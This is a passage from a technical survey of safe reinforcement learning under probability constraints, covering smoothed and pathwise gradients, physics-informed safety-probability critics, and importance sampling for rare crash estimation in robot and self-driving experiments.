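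Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments did not meet the conditions on the number of episodes or the step size, and that the guarantees are loose compared with the observed safety. Their estimates are also biased because the experiments use learned critics, take several optimiser steps per batch and omit the discount weighting from the policy gradient. They have no tight bounds on these biases.

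The short segments also appear to bias the gradient. In the squatting task, each update runs 4,096 copies of the simulation for 24 steps, and the safety gradient leaves out everything after the segment ends. An action therefore gets credit for at most half a second of consequences in a 10-second episode. The drone's segments last only a quarter of a second, although its half-second forecast partly compensates.

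### Results on the two robots

The humanoid was a Unitree G1, trained in simulation to walk, squat and crawl. The drone, a Crazyflie, had to avoid obstacles, some of which flew towards it, while flying to a target that moved every five seconds. The last column shows how few unsafe steps each batch may contain under the unsmoothed constraint, ignoring discounting.

| Task | Safety limit | Steps per update | Unsafe steps allowed |
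|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | Base at least 0.67 m high, limited tilt, centre of pressure within the feet's support area | 65,536 | 13 |
| Squatting | Base at least 0.4 m high | 98,304 | 20 |
| Crawling | Base and head at most 0.2 m high | 98,304 | 20 |
| Drone flight | At least 0.1 m from obstacles and the arena's edge | 196,608 | 10 |

These small numbers make the estimate of C noisy near the limit, especially because unsafe steps tend to occur in a row. With the raw indicator, the same amount of simulation would give at most 200 pass-or-fail results per update, and the algorithm would have to run each episode to its end.

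Mestres and colleagues trained each method with five random seeds and plotted the average reward and the share of episodes with a violation. In walking, RSGF-RL had far fewer violations than ordinary PPO and eventually earned a similar reward. It also learned to squat and crawl within the height limits, which PPO did not. In drone flight, it earned about as much as PPO and kept violations low throughout training. PPO's reward already included penalties for unsafe flight, and increasing them made training unstable.

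RSGF-RL was compared with two other constrained methods on squatting only. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) limits how far the policy can move and uses a linear approximation of the constraint. RSGF-RL was safer than CPO and better at the task. PPO-Lagrangian, which learns a multiplier like λ, earned about the same reward as RSGF-RL but with more violations.

Plain PPO with a fixed safety penalty did about as well as RSGF-RL on squatting when the penalty had the right weight. This suggests that the filter helped there mainly by removing the need to search for that weight. But the filter has its own settings, and one of them, α, differed by a factor of 5,000 between the humanoid and the drone.

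The trained policies also worked on the real robots without further training, and the real drone avoided approaching obstacles. Mestres and colleagues do not report a failure rate for the hardware, so these tests cannot confirm the 90% and 95% targets. They say the raw indicator stalls learning, which fits the arithmetic above, but they do not plot a run with it or test why learning stalls.

### Differentiating through a model

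Another approach replaces the indicator with a smooth function that has a useful derivative, then differentiates that function through a model of the environment. *Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian for Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Mu et al., 2021) used this approach for a car following another car. *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (Peng, Duan et al., 2021) extended the work to a real robot.

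Both versions replace each state's factor in the product G with

φ(z) = (1 + b₁τ) / (1 + b₂τ · e^(−z/τ))

where z is the distance to the limit, positive on the safe side, and b₁ and b₂ are constants. The width τ controls how sharply the function falls from about 1 to 0. Multiplying these factors along a simulated episode gives a smooth version of G. The computer then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter of the policy affected it. This is the pathwise estimator, which gives zero for the original step function.

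As τ approaches zero, the gradient of the smoothed average approaches ∇p under mild conditions. Peng and colleagues use the smoothed function only for this gradient and still estimate p by counting safe episodes.

### Choosing the width

A wide smoothing function biases the gradient because it changes the safety values assigned to states that are clearly safe or clearly unsafe. A narrow one has little bias, but only the few episodes that end up on its slope contribute to the gradient, each with a very large derivative.

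The one-decision example with Gaussian noise shows the size of both effects. A straight ramp centred on the limit now replaces the step, and the limit stays two standard deviations from the mean. The last column combines the bias with the sampling noise for 4,096 episodes, the number Peng and colleagues used.

| Ramp width | Episodes on the ramp | Bias in the gradient | R | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
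| 2σ | 16% | +46% | 11 | 46% |
| σ | 6.1% | +12% | 20 | 14% |
| 0.5σ | 2.8% | +3% | 37 | 10% |
| 0.1σ | 0.54% | +0.1% | 184 | 21% |
| 0.01σ | 0.054% | under 0.01% | 1,850 | 67% |

For narrow ramps, halving the width doubles R. More episodes reduce the noise but not the bias, so the best ramp is narrower when the batch is larger.

Smoothing gains almost nothing when the episode has only one decision. The score-function estimator with the mean as its baseline has no bias and an R of 42, which also gives an error of about 10%. Smoothing helps when the episode contains decisions that do not affect safety. If the same parameter sets all 20 velocities and only one of them matters, R rises to 187 for the score-function estimator. It stays at 37 for the half-σ ramp, which uses the model, where the other 19 velocities have no effect on the margin.

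As in the earlier ramp example, a small batch may also miss a narrow ramp and so hide the noise. Suh and colleagues call this problem *empirical bias*.

### The car-following experiment

In the simulation, a car earns more reward for driving fast and close behind another car whose speed varies at random. It must keep a gap of more than 2 metres for 40 steps of 0.1 seconds, with a probability of 90% in one test and 99.9% in another. The model is linear and known exactly.

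Peng and colleagues also changed the multiplier by adding a term proportional to the current shortfall in safety to the usual running total of past shortfalls. They slow or stop the running total when the shortfall is large, because otherwise the total can overshoot. With a target of 99.9%, even a perfectly safe policy exceeds it by only 0.001, so an excessive total takes a very long time to come down.

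Over five runs, their method met both targets and earned the most reward of the methods that did. A penalty based only on the current shortfall missed the targets, and the usual multiplier oscillated at 90%. All these methods used the smoothed gradient, so the comparison tests the multiplier.

To test the gradient, they replaced it with PPO, following Paternain and colleagues' approach. The smoothed version reached 99.9% safety within about 250 updates, at least five times faster than PPO. They attribute the difference to PPO's need to learn an accurate cost critic first. Speed here is measured in updates, each with a batch of 4,096 state-action pairs. If the smoothed version also simulated 40 steps from each pair, as its settings suggest, it used far more simulation per update than PPO. It also had the exact derivatives of the car's dynamics.

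With τ = 0.001, φ falls from 90% to 10% of its height over about 4 millimetres, which is surprisingly narrow, and at 99.9% safety only about four episodes in a batch of 4,096 fail. Most batches should therefore produce almost no gradient. The first paper keeps only the direction of the safety gradient and rescales it to the same length as the reward gradient, which may explain why training still worked. Even a tiny derivative from the episode closest to the limit then produces a full-sized update.

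The real-robot experiment used τ = 0.07. If z is in metres, φ doesn't reach half its height until about 24 centimetres past the limit, so the smoothing is substantial. The robot had to keep its centre at least 0.9 metres from a moving obstacle's centre with 99% probability. It avoided the obstacle in all five test scenarios, including two in which the obstacle tried to hit or block it. Five successes are weak evidence that the robot met the 99% requirement, because they are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 45% at the 95% confidence level.

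### Shrinking the width and mixing estimators

Recent work on other control problems shows the same tradeoff. *SNAPO* (2026), a method for training controllers through a differentiable simulator, smooths hard constraints so that gradients can cross their boundaries, although this shifts the optimum. *Efficient Learning of Differentiable MPC Policies on the GPU via Smoothed ADMM* (2026) studies controllers that plan by solving an optimisation problem at each step. In its example with a moving mass, gradient descent stalled when the constraints were hard or weakly smoothed, but with enough smoothing it reached the best parameter value from both starting points.

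Starting with a wide function and narrowing it during training is one way to get the benefits of both widths. *Low-thrust Interplanetary Trajectories with Missed Thrust Events* (2025), which plans spacecraft routes under a probability constraint, makes the width proportional to k^(−1/3) at iteration k, so after 1,000 iterations the width is a tenth of its starting value. In the ramp example, R would be up to ten times higher by then, so the later updates need smaller steps or larger batches.

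Another option is to combine the pathwise and score-function gradients, as Onoda and colleagues do, giving more weight to whichever has the lower measured variance. In a simulated tennis task, where the ball's impacts on the paddle make the outcome jump, both the pathwise estimator and this mixture stalled. The mixture kept improving when the algorithm used only the score-function gradient wherever a statistical test suggested a jump.

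## A safety probability learned with a differential equation

A known model of the environment also determines how the safety probability varies from state to state, so a critic can learn from this relationship as well as from sampled outcomes. Hoshino and Nakahira (2024), in *Physics-informed RL for Maximal Safety Probability Estimation*, train on a reward of 1 or 0 given only at the last step and use a differential equation to supply information missing from the samples.

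The method estimates p(x, h), the probability that a system in state x stays safe for a further time h if it always takes the safest available action.

### From a product to a sum

Most algorithms that learn a critic need the return to be a sum of rewards, each depending only on the current state and action. The safety indicator G is instead a product of per-step indicators, and taking logarithms seems the obvious way to turn it into a sum.

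Taking the logarithm of each step's safety indicator to turn their product into a sum of rewards doesn't work. The logarithm is 0 for a safe step and minus infinity for an unsafe one, so every policy that can fail has an expected return of minus infinity, whether it fails in 1% of episodes or 99%. Taking the logarithm of the safety probability instead gives a sum of terms log P(step k is safe | all earlier steps were safe). Hoshino and Nakahira point out that these terms depend on the earlier steps as well as the current state, so the algorithm can't use them as rewards.

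Hoshino and Nakahira solve this without putting the whole history in the state, which would make the state grow at every step. They add a single number, the time left. If the system leaves the safe set, it enters an *absorbing state*, where it stays and receives no reward. If it is still in the safe set when time runs out, it receives a reward of 1, and all other rewards are 0. A safe crossing of the room therefore produces a string of zeros and a final 1, while a crossing that clips the table produces only zeros. The rewards sum to G, so their expected sum is exactly the safety probability.

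The reward is still one bit, but standard methods can now learn from it. Because the clock ends every episode, these methods don't need the discount factor that made Pan and colleagues' bound so loose on long tasks. The clock also gives the critic the time remaining, which Chen and colleagues' two-number critic did not take into account.

### The equation

Over a very short time, the system moves a little and the time remaining decreases a little. The current safety probability must equal its average over the places where the system may be a moment later.

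Suppose the state is a single position x that moves with average velocity f and random disturbances of size σ. In a short time Δt it changes by fΔt + σ√Δt · ε, where ε is a standard normal draw. Expanding the average to first order in Δt gives

**∂p/∂h = f · ∂p/∂x + ½σ² · ∂²p/∂x²**

The left side describes how a longer horizon changes p. The first term on the right describes the average motion towards safer or riskier positions, and the second describes how noise mixes neighbouring positions. If an agent chooses the action, f depends on that choice. The highest achievable p then satisfies the equation with the action that maximises the right side. This version is called a Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation.

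Two boundary conditions complete the problem. With no time left, p is 1 everywhere inside the safe set. At the edge of the safe set, p is 0 whenever any time is left.

For a robot that drifts at random beside a wall without steering, the solution is p = 2Φ(x/(σ√h)) − 1, where x is the distance to the wall, σ is the standard deviation of the drift after one second, h is the time in seconds, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If x is 20 centimetres and σ is 10 centimetres, the robot has a 95% chance of not hitting the wall within one second and a 68% chance of not hitting it within four.

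### Learning where no failure was sampled

Hoshino and Nakahira represent p with a *physics-informed neural network*, which is an ordinary network trained with a penalty for violating a known equation. They add it to a deep Q-network (DQN), an algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state and usually takes the best one. The training loss has three parts:

- the usual DQN error on sampled transitions;
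- the squared difference between the two sides of the equation, at randomly chosen states and times;
- the squared error in the boundary conditions.

The last two parts require no episodes. The computer can differentiate the network at any state, including states that the robot has never visited.

If no sampled robot ever hit the wall, every position looks perfectly safe in the data. The boundary penalty forces p to 0 at the wall, but the network could satisfy it with a p that drops from 1 to 0 over the last millimetre. A drop that sharp has a very large second derivative, which violates the equation. Reducing the violation spreads the drop over neighbouring positions until its width matches the noise. The equation also links each horizon to slightly longer ones, so the network can learn about long episodes from short ones.

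The boundary conditions conflict at one place, the edge of the safe set with no time left, where p would have to be both 1 and 0. No continuous function can satisfy both, so Hoshino and Nakahira replace the final reward with a ramp that rises from 0 at the edge to 1 at a depth ε inside it. Peng and colleagues smoothed every step, but this ramp applies only to the last one, so an earlier violation still forfeits the whole reward. The ramp makes the estimate slightly too low, but the error vanishes as ε shrinks. In the wall example with four seconds left, a 1-centimetre ramp lowers p by only about 0.02 percentage points. The ramp's corners also need rounding before the equation holds in the ordinary sense.

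### Experiments with a small system

Hoshino and Nakahira tested the method on an unstable system with two state variables, one of which had to stay between −1 and 1 for 2 time units. The agent chose among five control values. They repeated each experiment eight times.

Plain DQN often failed to find a safe policy. With the equation, the agent found one, and its safety rose after fewer samples, especially early in training. *Reward shaping*, which adds a small reward at every step for staying far from the limit, worked about as well as the equation early in training. But with shaping, the return no longer represents a probability, so the critic no longer estimates the probability of staying safe.

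They then shortened the training episodes to 1.5 and 1 time units but still estimated the safety probability over 2. Shorter episodes contain fewer failures. When training used the boundary conditions but not the equation, the estimate became less accurate as failures became fewer. With the equation, the estimate stayed accurate when compared with direct simulation on a grid of 100 starting states. But too much weight on the equation made training unstable, and they had to reduce the weight for the shorter episodes.

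### Drifting round a corner

*Autonomous Drifting Based on Maximal Safety Probability Learning* (Hoshino, Li and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to a car in the driving simulator CARLA. The state had 15 numbers plus the clock, and the agent chose among 25 combinations of steering and throttle. The car entered a racing corner at 30 metres per second, already sliding, and had to stay within 8 metres of the centre line. The only reward was the 1 or 0 at the end of the episode.

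The chosen agent drifted through the corner in all 20 test runs without hitting the edge of the track, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 14% at the 95% confidence level. In training, six of the eight runs at the lowest of four learning rates collapsed to zero reward. A few runs collapsed even at the best rate, and Hoshino and colleagues left those out of their plot.

They credit the equation with making the sparse reward sufficient, but they did not train an agent without it for comparison. The equation was also approximate, because they used a simplified model of the car and dropped the noise term. Dropping that term removes the second derivative, so information travels only along the car's predicted path and does not spread sideways to neighbouring states. In an easier lane-keeping task, different agents learned different safety probabilities for the same situations, and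 the study leaves checking the accuracy of those probabilities to future work.

### When the equation is satisfied by a wrong answer

*Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (Hoshino and Nakahira, 2026) extends the method to tasks in which the system must reach a target without entering an unsafe region. Reaching the target also freezes the state, and an episode earns the final reward only if its state is frozen at the target.

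The first test was a one-dimensional problem with a known solution, on which each of three methods was trained ten times. TD3, which used only sampled outcomes, found a good policy every time, but its probabilities were less accurate. A method that used only the equation and its boundary conditions failed in six runs. Those runs found nearly trivial solutions that were wrong but almost satisfied the equation at the sampled points, violating it no more than the successful runs did.

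A constant function has no slope or curvature, so it satisfies the equation. A network can be almost constant and still match the boundary values by changing sharply in a thin layer. If few of the sampled points fall in that layer, the penalty stays small. Comparing the critic with sampled episodes revealed the error, so the 2026 method starts with sampled outcomes alone and adds the equation gradually. All ten runs of this method found a near-optimal policy, with probabilities about as accurate as those from the successful equation-only runs.

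The second test was a drifting car with seven state variables and a clock. Starting from random states across the whole range did not work, because most episodes ended without reaching the target. Hoshino and Nakahira had to start near the target and widen the range of starting states during 5 million updates of ordinary TD3. They added the equation only after that, and an AI coding agent adjusted the equation's weight between rounds. This weakens the 2024 paper's suggestion that the equation can make up for a sparse reward, because in this harder task ordinary reinforcement learning had to find a workable policy first.

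Training with the equation made the critic somewhat more accurate, though some of the improvement may reflect longer training. Its mean squared error, measured against simulated outcomes, was 0.0586 after 15 million updates, compared with 0.0657 and 0.0636 for two versions trained with TD3 alone. The improvement came in states far from those the TD3 policy visited; near them, TD3 alone was more accurate. A mean squared error of 0.0586 corresponds to a typical error of 24 percentage points. Unless much of that is noise in the simulated reference values, the critic is too inaccurate to distinguish a 95% safe state from an 80% safe one.

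### Gradients with respect to the state

The derivatives in the equation describe how the safety probability changes with the robot's position. Even accurate estimates of them are not estimates of the policy gradient ∇p, which describes how that probability changes with the policy's parameters.

State gradients are hard to estimate from simulation. In the wall example with four seconds left, moving the robot 1 centimetre further from the wall raises p by about 2.4 percentage points. Estimating that difference from 1,000 simulated runs at each position gives a standard error of about 2.1 points. Comparing positions 10 centimetres apart reduces the relative noise but underestimates the slope by 24%, because p does not change linearly with distance.

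Wang, Chern and Nakahira (2024), in *Generalizable Physics-Informed Learning for Stochastic Safety-Critical Systems*, measured how much the equation helps. They trained a network to predict the probability that a system drifting in one dimension returns to the safe region within a given time. The training estimates came from 1,000 simulated runs per point and covered only 40% of the states and times on which they tested the network.

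| Method | Average error in the probability | Average error in the state gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Spline fitted to the simulations | 0.092 | – |
| Network without the equation | 0.015 | – |
| Network with the equation | 0.003 | 0.0006 |
| Direct simulation | – | 0.0278 |

The gradient error was 46 times smaller with the equation than with direct simulation. The test favoured the equation, since the network had the exact dynamics of a very simple system and the simulated values were not smoothed before differencing.

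These gradients can be used to correct a controller while it runs. *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificate for Long-term Safety* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2021) uses the safety probability and its first and second derivatives to restrict each action, without a policy gradient. The controller evaluates only the immediate future, but the restriction keeps the long-term safety probability from falling below a chosen level.

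### Using the learned probability as a critic

A learned probability could reduce the noise in a policy gradient in two ways. The first keeps the score-function estimator and uses p(x, h) as a baseline for each state. Such a baseline, combined with an exact critic, removed most of the noise for the steering robot with a lamp.

The second drops the score and differentiates the critic itself. If Q is the safety probability after taking action a, the chain rule gives the effect of the policy's parameters as

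∇Q = (∂Q/∂a) · ∇a

A policy update can use the state gradient to calculate how a change in action affects safety. In the example, steering away from the wall 2 centimetres per second faster for half a second moves the robot 1 centimetre, which raises the safety probability by about 2.4 percentage points. TD3 updates its policy by following the critic's slope, and so does Hoshino and Nakahira's 2026 method, which uses TD3. The resulting gradient estimate has no factor of 1/σ from exploration noise, but any error in the critic's slope biases it. A critic can have accurate values and still have a poor slope, so Wang, Chern and Nakahira's result on gradients matters for training. None of these studies measured the noise or bias of the resulting policy gradient.

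The 2024 method estimates safety under the safest possible actions. This is a problem when the robot also has a task, because the policy gradient depends on safety under the current policy. The maximum safety probability is still a valid baseline, because it depends only on the state and the clock. But it would be biased as a critic, because it is calculated as if the robot will give up its task and drive as safely as possible from the next step on.

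### Known dynamics, smoothness and dimension

The equation contains f and σ, so the method needs a model of both the average motion and the noise. The theory also requires the safe set to have a smooth edge and the dynamics to be smooth, which rules out the sudden contacts of a walking robot's feet. It assumes that noise acts directly on every state variable, but in most mechanical systems disturbances act directly on velocities and only indirectly on positions. Wang and colleagues still obtained estimates close to those from simulation for a pendulum on a cart, which has four state variables and noise on two of them, but their guarantees do not cover that case.

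The main guarantee bounds the network's largest error in terms of its average violation of the equation and the boundary conditions. The bound weakens quickly as state variables are added. To halve the part that comes from the equation, the average violation must fall 8-fold with one state variable and 512-fold with seven. The bound also grows with the steepness of the network's output, so it gives little protection against a thin layer like the one described above.

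Conventional solvers compute p on a grid and typically handle up to four or five state variables. In *Neural Spline Operators for Risk Quantification in Stochastic Systems*, Wang, Romagnoli and colleagues (2025) estimated safety for a system with 14. They trained one network for many systems, building it from smooth curves whose end points can match the boundary conditions exactly. Its estimates differed from simulation by 0.0074 on average. Each new system took 56 seconds, compared with 4,618 for simulation and 2,080 for a conventional solver. Including 3,999 seconds of training, the network takes less total time than the solver from the second system on. But the 14 variables came from seven linked springs that split mathematically into seven independent pairs, so the network only had to solve two-dimensional problems and multiply the answers.

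*Fractional Risk Analysis of Stochastic Systems with Jumps and Memory* (2026) extends the equation to systems with sudden jumps and to systems whose past affects their future motion. It leaves better methods for high-dimensional systems to future work.

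## Driving simulations in which crashes are rare

City traffic has far too many variables for a conventional equation solver, but the people who run a driving simulator control the other road users, so they can make dangerous situations more common and then correct the results for the change. This technique is called *importance sampling*. Most studies use it to measure how often a fixed driver crashes, and using it to make the driver safer is harder.

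### Counting crashes

Suppose a car crashes in one episode out of 100,000. The noise-to-signal ratio for counting crashes is p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of no crash. This is about 100,000, so estimating the crash probability with a relative error of 10% takes about ten million episodes. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) use the same formula in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* and get 100 billion episodes for a failure probability of one in a billion.

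The gradient usually takes more. If a crash scores −1 and a safe episode scores 0, the ratio for the gradient is

R = E[‖S‖² | crash] / ((1 − p) · ‖E[S | crash]‖²) − 1

This ratio is never lower than the ratio for counting, and equals it only if every crash has the same score. In the Gaussian example where one decision out of 20 matters, estimating the gradient takes about 19.5 million episodes. If the square of the crashes' average score is only 1% of their mean squared score, it takes a billion. This limit did not apply to the steering robot without its lamp, because safety was rewarded.

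Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, argue that this noise is a root cause of the difficulty of making self-driving cars safe. They estimate that a car as safe as a human driver would travel about 100 million miles, on average, for each fatal crash.

### Sampling from an altered distribution

Let P(τ) be the probability of an episode in ordinary traffic and P̃(τ) its probability in the altered simulation. The method has three steps:

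1. Run episodes in the altered simulation.
2. Give each episode the weight w = P(τ)/P̃(τ), which is small if the alteration made that episode more common.
3. Average w · (1 − G), so that each crash counts as w crashes and each safe episode as none.

The average is correct because P̃ cancels:

Σ P̃(τ) · (P(τ)/P̃(τ)) · (1 − G) = Σ P(τ) · (1 − G) = 1 − p

The only condition is that every crash possible in ordinary traffic must also be possible in the altered simulation.

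Suppose another driver cuts in with probability 1/1,000 and then brakes hard with probability 1/100, and the car crashes exactly when both happen. The crash probability is 1/100,000. If the simulation raises both probabilities to one half, one episode in four ends in a crash, and each crash gets the weight (0.001/0.5) · (0.01/0.5) = 0.00004. The expected value of the weighted estimate is a quarter of 0.00004, or 0.00001, which equals the original crash probability. R falls from about 100,000 to 3, so 300 episodes give the same relative precision as ten million did before.

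Making the other driver always cut in and always brake would be better still. Every episode then ends in a crash with a weight of exactly 0.00001, so the variance is zero and one episode is enough. In general, the ideal distribution contains only crashes, in their natural proportions:

P\*(τ) = P(τ) · (1 − G) / (1 − p)

We can't start from this distribution because its formula contains 1 − p, the number the simulation is supposed to estimate, so practical methods try to approach the distribution instead.

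### More crashes and a worse estimate

A simulation altered to produce many crashes can still give noisy estimates. Suppose the braking of the car in front follows a standard normal distribution and a crash occurs when it exceeds 4.26 standard deviations, so the crash probability is again one in 100,000. The altered simulation adds a constant to the braking value.

| Shift in braking (standard deviations) | Episodes with a crash | R | Episodes for a 10% error |
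|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001% | 100,000 | 10 million |
| 2 | 1.2% | 101 | 10,000 |
| 4.26 | 50% | 4.8 | 480 |
| 7 | 99.7% | 186 | 19,000 |
| 9 | over 99.99% | 279,000 | 28 million |

With a shift of 9, almost every episode ends in a crash, yet the estimate is noisier than with no alteration. Most of the simulated crashes involve braking so extreme that it almost never happens in ordinary traffic, so their weights are close to zero. Crashes just above the limit matter most, but the altered simulation rarely produces them. A batch of 1,000 episodes usually gives an estimate more than 100 times too low. A warning sign is that one or two episodes carry nearly all the weight.

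*Defensive importance sampling* limits the size of the weights by drawing some of the episodes from ordinary traffic. If half of the episodes are ordinary and the weights account for the mixture, no weight can exceed 2, and R can be at most about twice its value with unaltered traffic.

### Weights over many steps

An episode's weight is the product of one factor for each of its many random events. The unknown dynamics cancel from this product, as they did from the score, because they are the same in both simulations. The weight is therefore the ratio of the probabilities of the other drivers' actions in the two simulations.

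Suppose another driver swerves with probability 1% at each step, and the altered simulation raises this to 10%. Each swerve multiplies an episode's weight by 0.1, and each step without one multiplies it by 1.1. The average weight is always 1, but after 200 steps an episode with the expected 20 swerves has a weight of about 3 × 10⁻¹³, so almost all of the average comes from a few episodes with hardly any swerves. The mean squared weight grows by a factor of 1.09 per step, reaching 5.6 after 20 steps and 30 million after 200.

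Swerves that could never have caused a crash add to this noise as much as dangerous ones do. If only 10 of the 200 steps matter and the simulation alters only those, the mean squared weight is only 2.4. According to Liu and Feng, the growth in variance is why most importance-sampling tests of self-driving cars cover only short scenes with a few other road users.

A long episode does not have to give unstable weights, however. Let v(s) be the probability of a crash from state s onwards. If each action of the other drivers leads to a definite next state s′, the ideal distribution multiplies the action's natural probability by v(s′)/v(s). An action that doubles the danger becomes twice as likely. The weight after a crash is then

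(v(s₀)/v(s₁)) · (v(s₁)/v(s₂)) · … = v(s₀)

because v equals 1 at the crash and every other value cancels. All crashes from the same starting state therefore have the same weight, however long the episode.

When v is estimated, the cancellation is incomplete. If each factor in the weight has an independent error of 5%, R is about 0.65 after 200 steps. With errors of 30%, R rises to 30 million.

### Learning which disturbances cause failures

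Corso and colleagues train a sampler to approach the ideal distribution. In their test, a controller tries to balance a pendulum for 20 steps while the sampler chooses random pushes to disturb it. At first, real failures are too rare to learn from, so the algorithm treats the worst episodes, a fixed fraction of the total, as failures and tightens the definition as the sampler improves. The sampler's update multiplies the failure indicator by the weight and the score, so it uses the score-function estimator to make failures more likely.

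The true failure probability was about 2.5 in 100,000 for pushes of a few fixed sizes and 2.0 in 100,000 for pushes of any size. Each method ran 50,000 episodes, in which plain sampling would produce only about one failure on average. The comparison includes the *cross-entropy method*, an older way to fit a sampler, in a version that did not use the pendulum's state. The table gives the average error over ten runs, as a percentage of the true probability.

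| Method | Fixed sizes | Any size |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 99% | 103% |
| Cross-entropy method, one sampler | 51% | 52% |
| Policy gradient, one sampler | 22% | 51% |
| Policy gradient, two samplers | 18% | 10% |
| Policy gradient, four samplers | 11% | 14% |

Plain sampling would need roughly two million episodes to match the 11% error. The best results may be more accurate than they look, because the reference values themselves have a standard error of 9% to 10%. They came from five million plain episodes, which contain only about 100 to 130 failures.

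The 51% error with one sampler arose because the pendulum can fall to the left or to the right, and a single Gaussian sampler tended to find only one side. It therefore missed about half the failure probability. The spread between runs was only two percentage points, so the estimate would have looked reliable despite the error. With two samplers, each could specialise in one side.

A learned baseline made the results worse. The values it had to learn were smaller than the failure rate, and Corso and colleagues suspect that the network could not represent such small numbers accurately. Early trials with high-dimensional disturbances failed altogether, a serious limitation for city traffic.

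### A left turn across traffic

In *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021) apply the step-by-step method to driving. A car with a fixed policy turns left at an intersection while the sampler controls one oncoming vehicle. The algorithm learns v(s) and uses it to adjust that vehicle's action probabilities. In the harder version, the true crash probability is 1.70 in a million.

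The learned sampler caused a crash in 75% of episodes, and the estimate settled after about 1,000 episodes. Xu and colleagues compare this with 1.76 million episodes for plain sampling, but that is only enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash. Plain sampling would need about 59 million episodes to reduce the error to 10%.

But the learned sampler did not reach 10% accuracy either. Over five runs, its estimates averaged about 2.8 in a million, with a standard deviation of 2.9 in a million. It found the right order of magnitude with very few episodes, but any single run could be far off.

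The cross-entropy method produced crashes even more often than the learned sampler, but its estimate was practically zero. Its estimate was also practically zero in the easier version, where the car actually crashed in 6.3% of episodes. Xu and colleagues suspect the method concentrated on a few kinds of crash. Crashes with tiny weights, as in the braking example, would produce the same pattern.

Root-mean-square error, the usual accuracy measure, hides this failure. Estimating the crash probability as zero gives an error of 1.70 in a million, which is lower than the learned sampler's error of 3.07 in a million.

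Importance sampling also helps less when failures are more common. On a lunar lander that failed about once in 770 episodes, the learned sampler's estimates varied three times as much as those from plain sampling.

### Dropping steps that are not critical

Most of a drive is uneventful even in altered traffic. In 2023, Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues published a method called *dense reinforcement learning* in *Nature*. It trains the surrounding vehicles to challenge a self-driving car, and it removes the uneventful steps from the training data. According to Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023), the method drops the long stretches in which other road users behave as expected and keeps the dangerous moments, such as a driver running a red light.

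Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, give a theorem that explains why training only on critical data can reduce the variance of the gradient estimate. It assumes that the uncritical data contribute zero to the gradient on average. Dropping them then leaves the expected gradient unchanged and never increases the variance. If the squared gradient samples are also unrelated to whether the data are critical, the new variance is at most the original variance multiplied by the critical share of the data. With one critical step in 1,000, the variance falls at least 1,000-fold.

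Liu and Feng say the variance grows exponentially with rarity, but they define rarity as a logarithm, so making critical events ten times rarer makes the variance at least about ten times larger.

For a pass-or-fail verdict, the first assumption holds exactly at any step where the choice of action has no effect on safety, as with the robot's lamp. Whether the second assumption holds depends on the baseline. Suppose each episode has 200 steps, one episode in 100,000 ends in a crash, and one in 100 contains a near miss. Each crash or near miss has 20 critical steps, and all steps have equally large scores on average.

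- If a safe episode scores 1 and a crash 0, dropping the uncritical steps reduces the variance about 1,000-fold, as the theorem predicts.
- If a safe episode scores 0 and a crash −1, only crashes contribute to the estimate. One step in ten is critical in those episodes, so dropping the rest reduces the variance only tenfold.

With all steps kept, the second scoring has 100,000 times less variance than the first. A good baseline can therefore provide most of the theorem's variance reduction, and dropping steps adds a smaller reduction.

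Dropping the wrong steps biases the gradient. A car that approaches a junction too fast may not be in immediate danger, so a filter based on danger would discard the decision to approach at that speed even if it later led to a crash, and the car would never learn to slow down earlier. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) proves that a version of dense reinforcement learning converges to the correct values, but only if the states flagged as critical include every state that is critical for the car under test. Simpler stand-in models of a car are used to flag these states, and the proof holds only if those models are diverse enough to cover the behavior of the car under test.

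The team drove a real car on an urban and a highway test track while software surrounded it with virtual traffic. Michigan Engineering reports 99.99% fewer test miles, or a factor of 10,000, though its headline gives a factor of 1,000. Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026) later put the reduction at 99.9%, which agrees with the headline. These figures describe how much faster the tests measure a finished car's safety, not how quickly the car learns.

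### From measuring a driver to improving one

Improving the car requires estimating the gradient, which calls for a different sampling distribution than estimating the crash probability. The best distribution for the gradient is proportional to P(τ) · (1 − G) · ‖S‖, so it favours crashes with large scores over other crashes. The gradient estimate generally still has some variance under this distribution, because different crashes push the parameters in different directions. In the 20-decision Gaussian example, a sampler that produced only crashes, in their natural proportions, would give the crash probability from a single episode, but would need about 95 episodes to estimate the gradient with a 10% error.

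The policy also changes with every update, so the sampler has to be updated too, although it still works after small changes. If training raises the braking that the car survives from 4.26 to 5 standard deviations and the sampler's shift stays at 4.26, R rises only from 4.8 to 8.4. But if an update introduces a new kind of crash, the sampler may never produce it. In the 2026 Michigan Engineering article, Henry Liu describes a *seesaw problem*, in which training solves one problem and another then appears. Xu and colleagues left training safer agents to future work.

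*FIRE* (Siew, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) uses importance sampling to learn a better policy, but in an easier setting. Its agent decides where to place a mobile user's computing job and its backup on a network of servers that occasionally fail. The agent trains in a simulator that makes failures more common, roughly in proportion to their contribution to the total cost, and weights correct each update for the true failure rate. The paper proves that the learned policy converges to the optimal one.

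The server example is easier than driving for two reasons. First, the agent's actions do not affect whether a server fails, so improving the policy does not change which failures are likely, whereas a car's crashes depend on how it drives. Second, the algorithm updates its estimates one step at a time, so it avoids multiplying weights over a whole episode, which an estimator that uses the final verdict has to do.

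Training in altered traffic without weighting the episodes is simpler, but the car then learns to avoid crashes in that traffic instead of ordinary traffic. If half of all drivers cut in during training, for example, the car may brake needlessly for ordinary drivers. That may be acceptable if the extra caution has few drawbacks.

### Near misses and recoverable states

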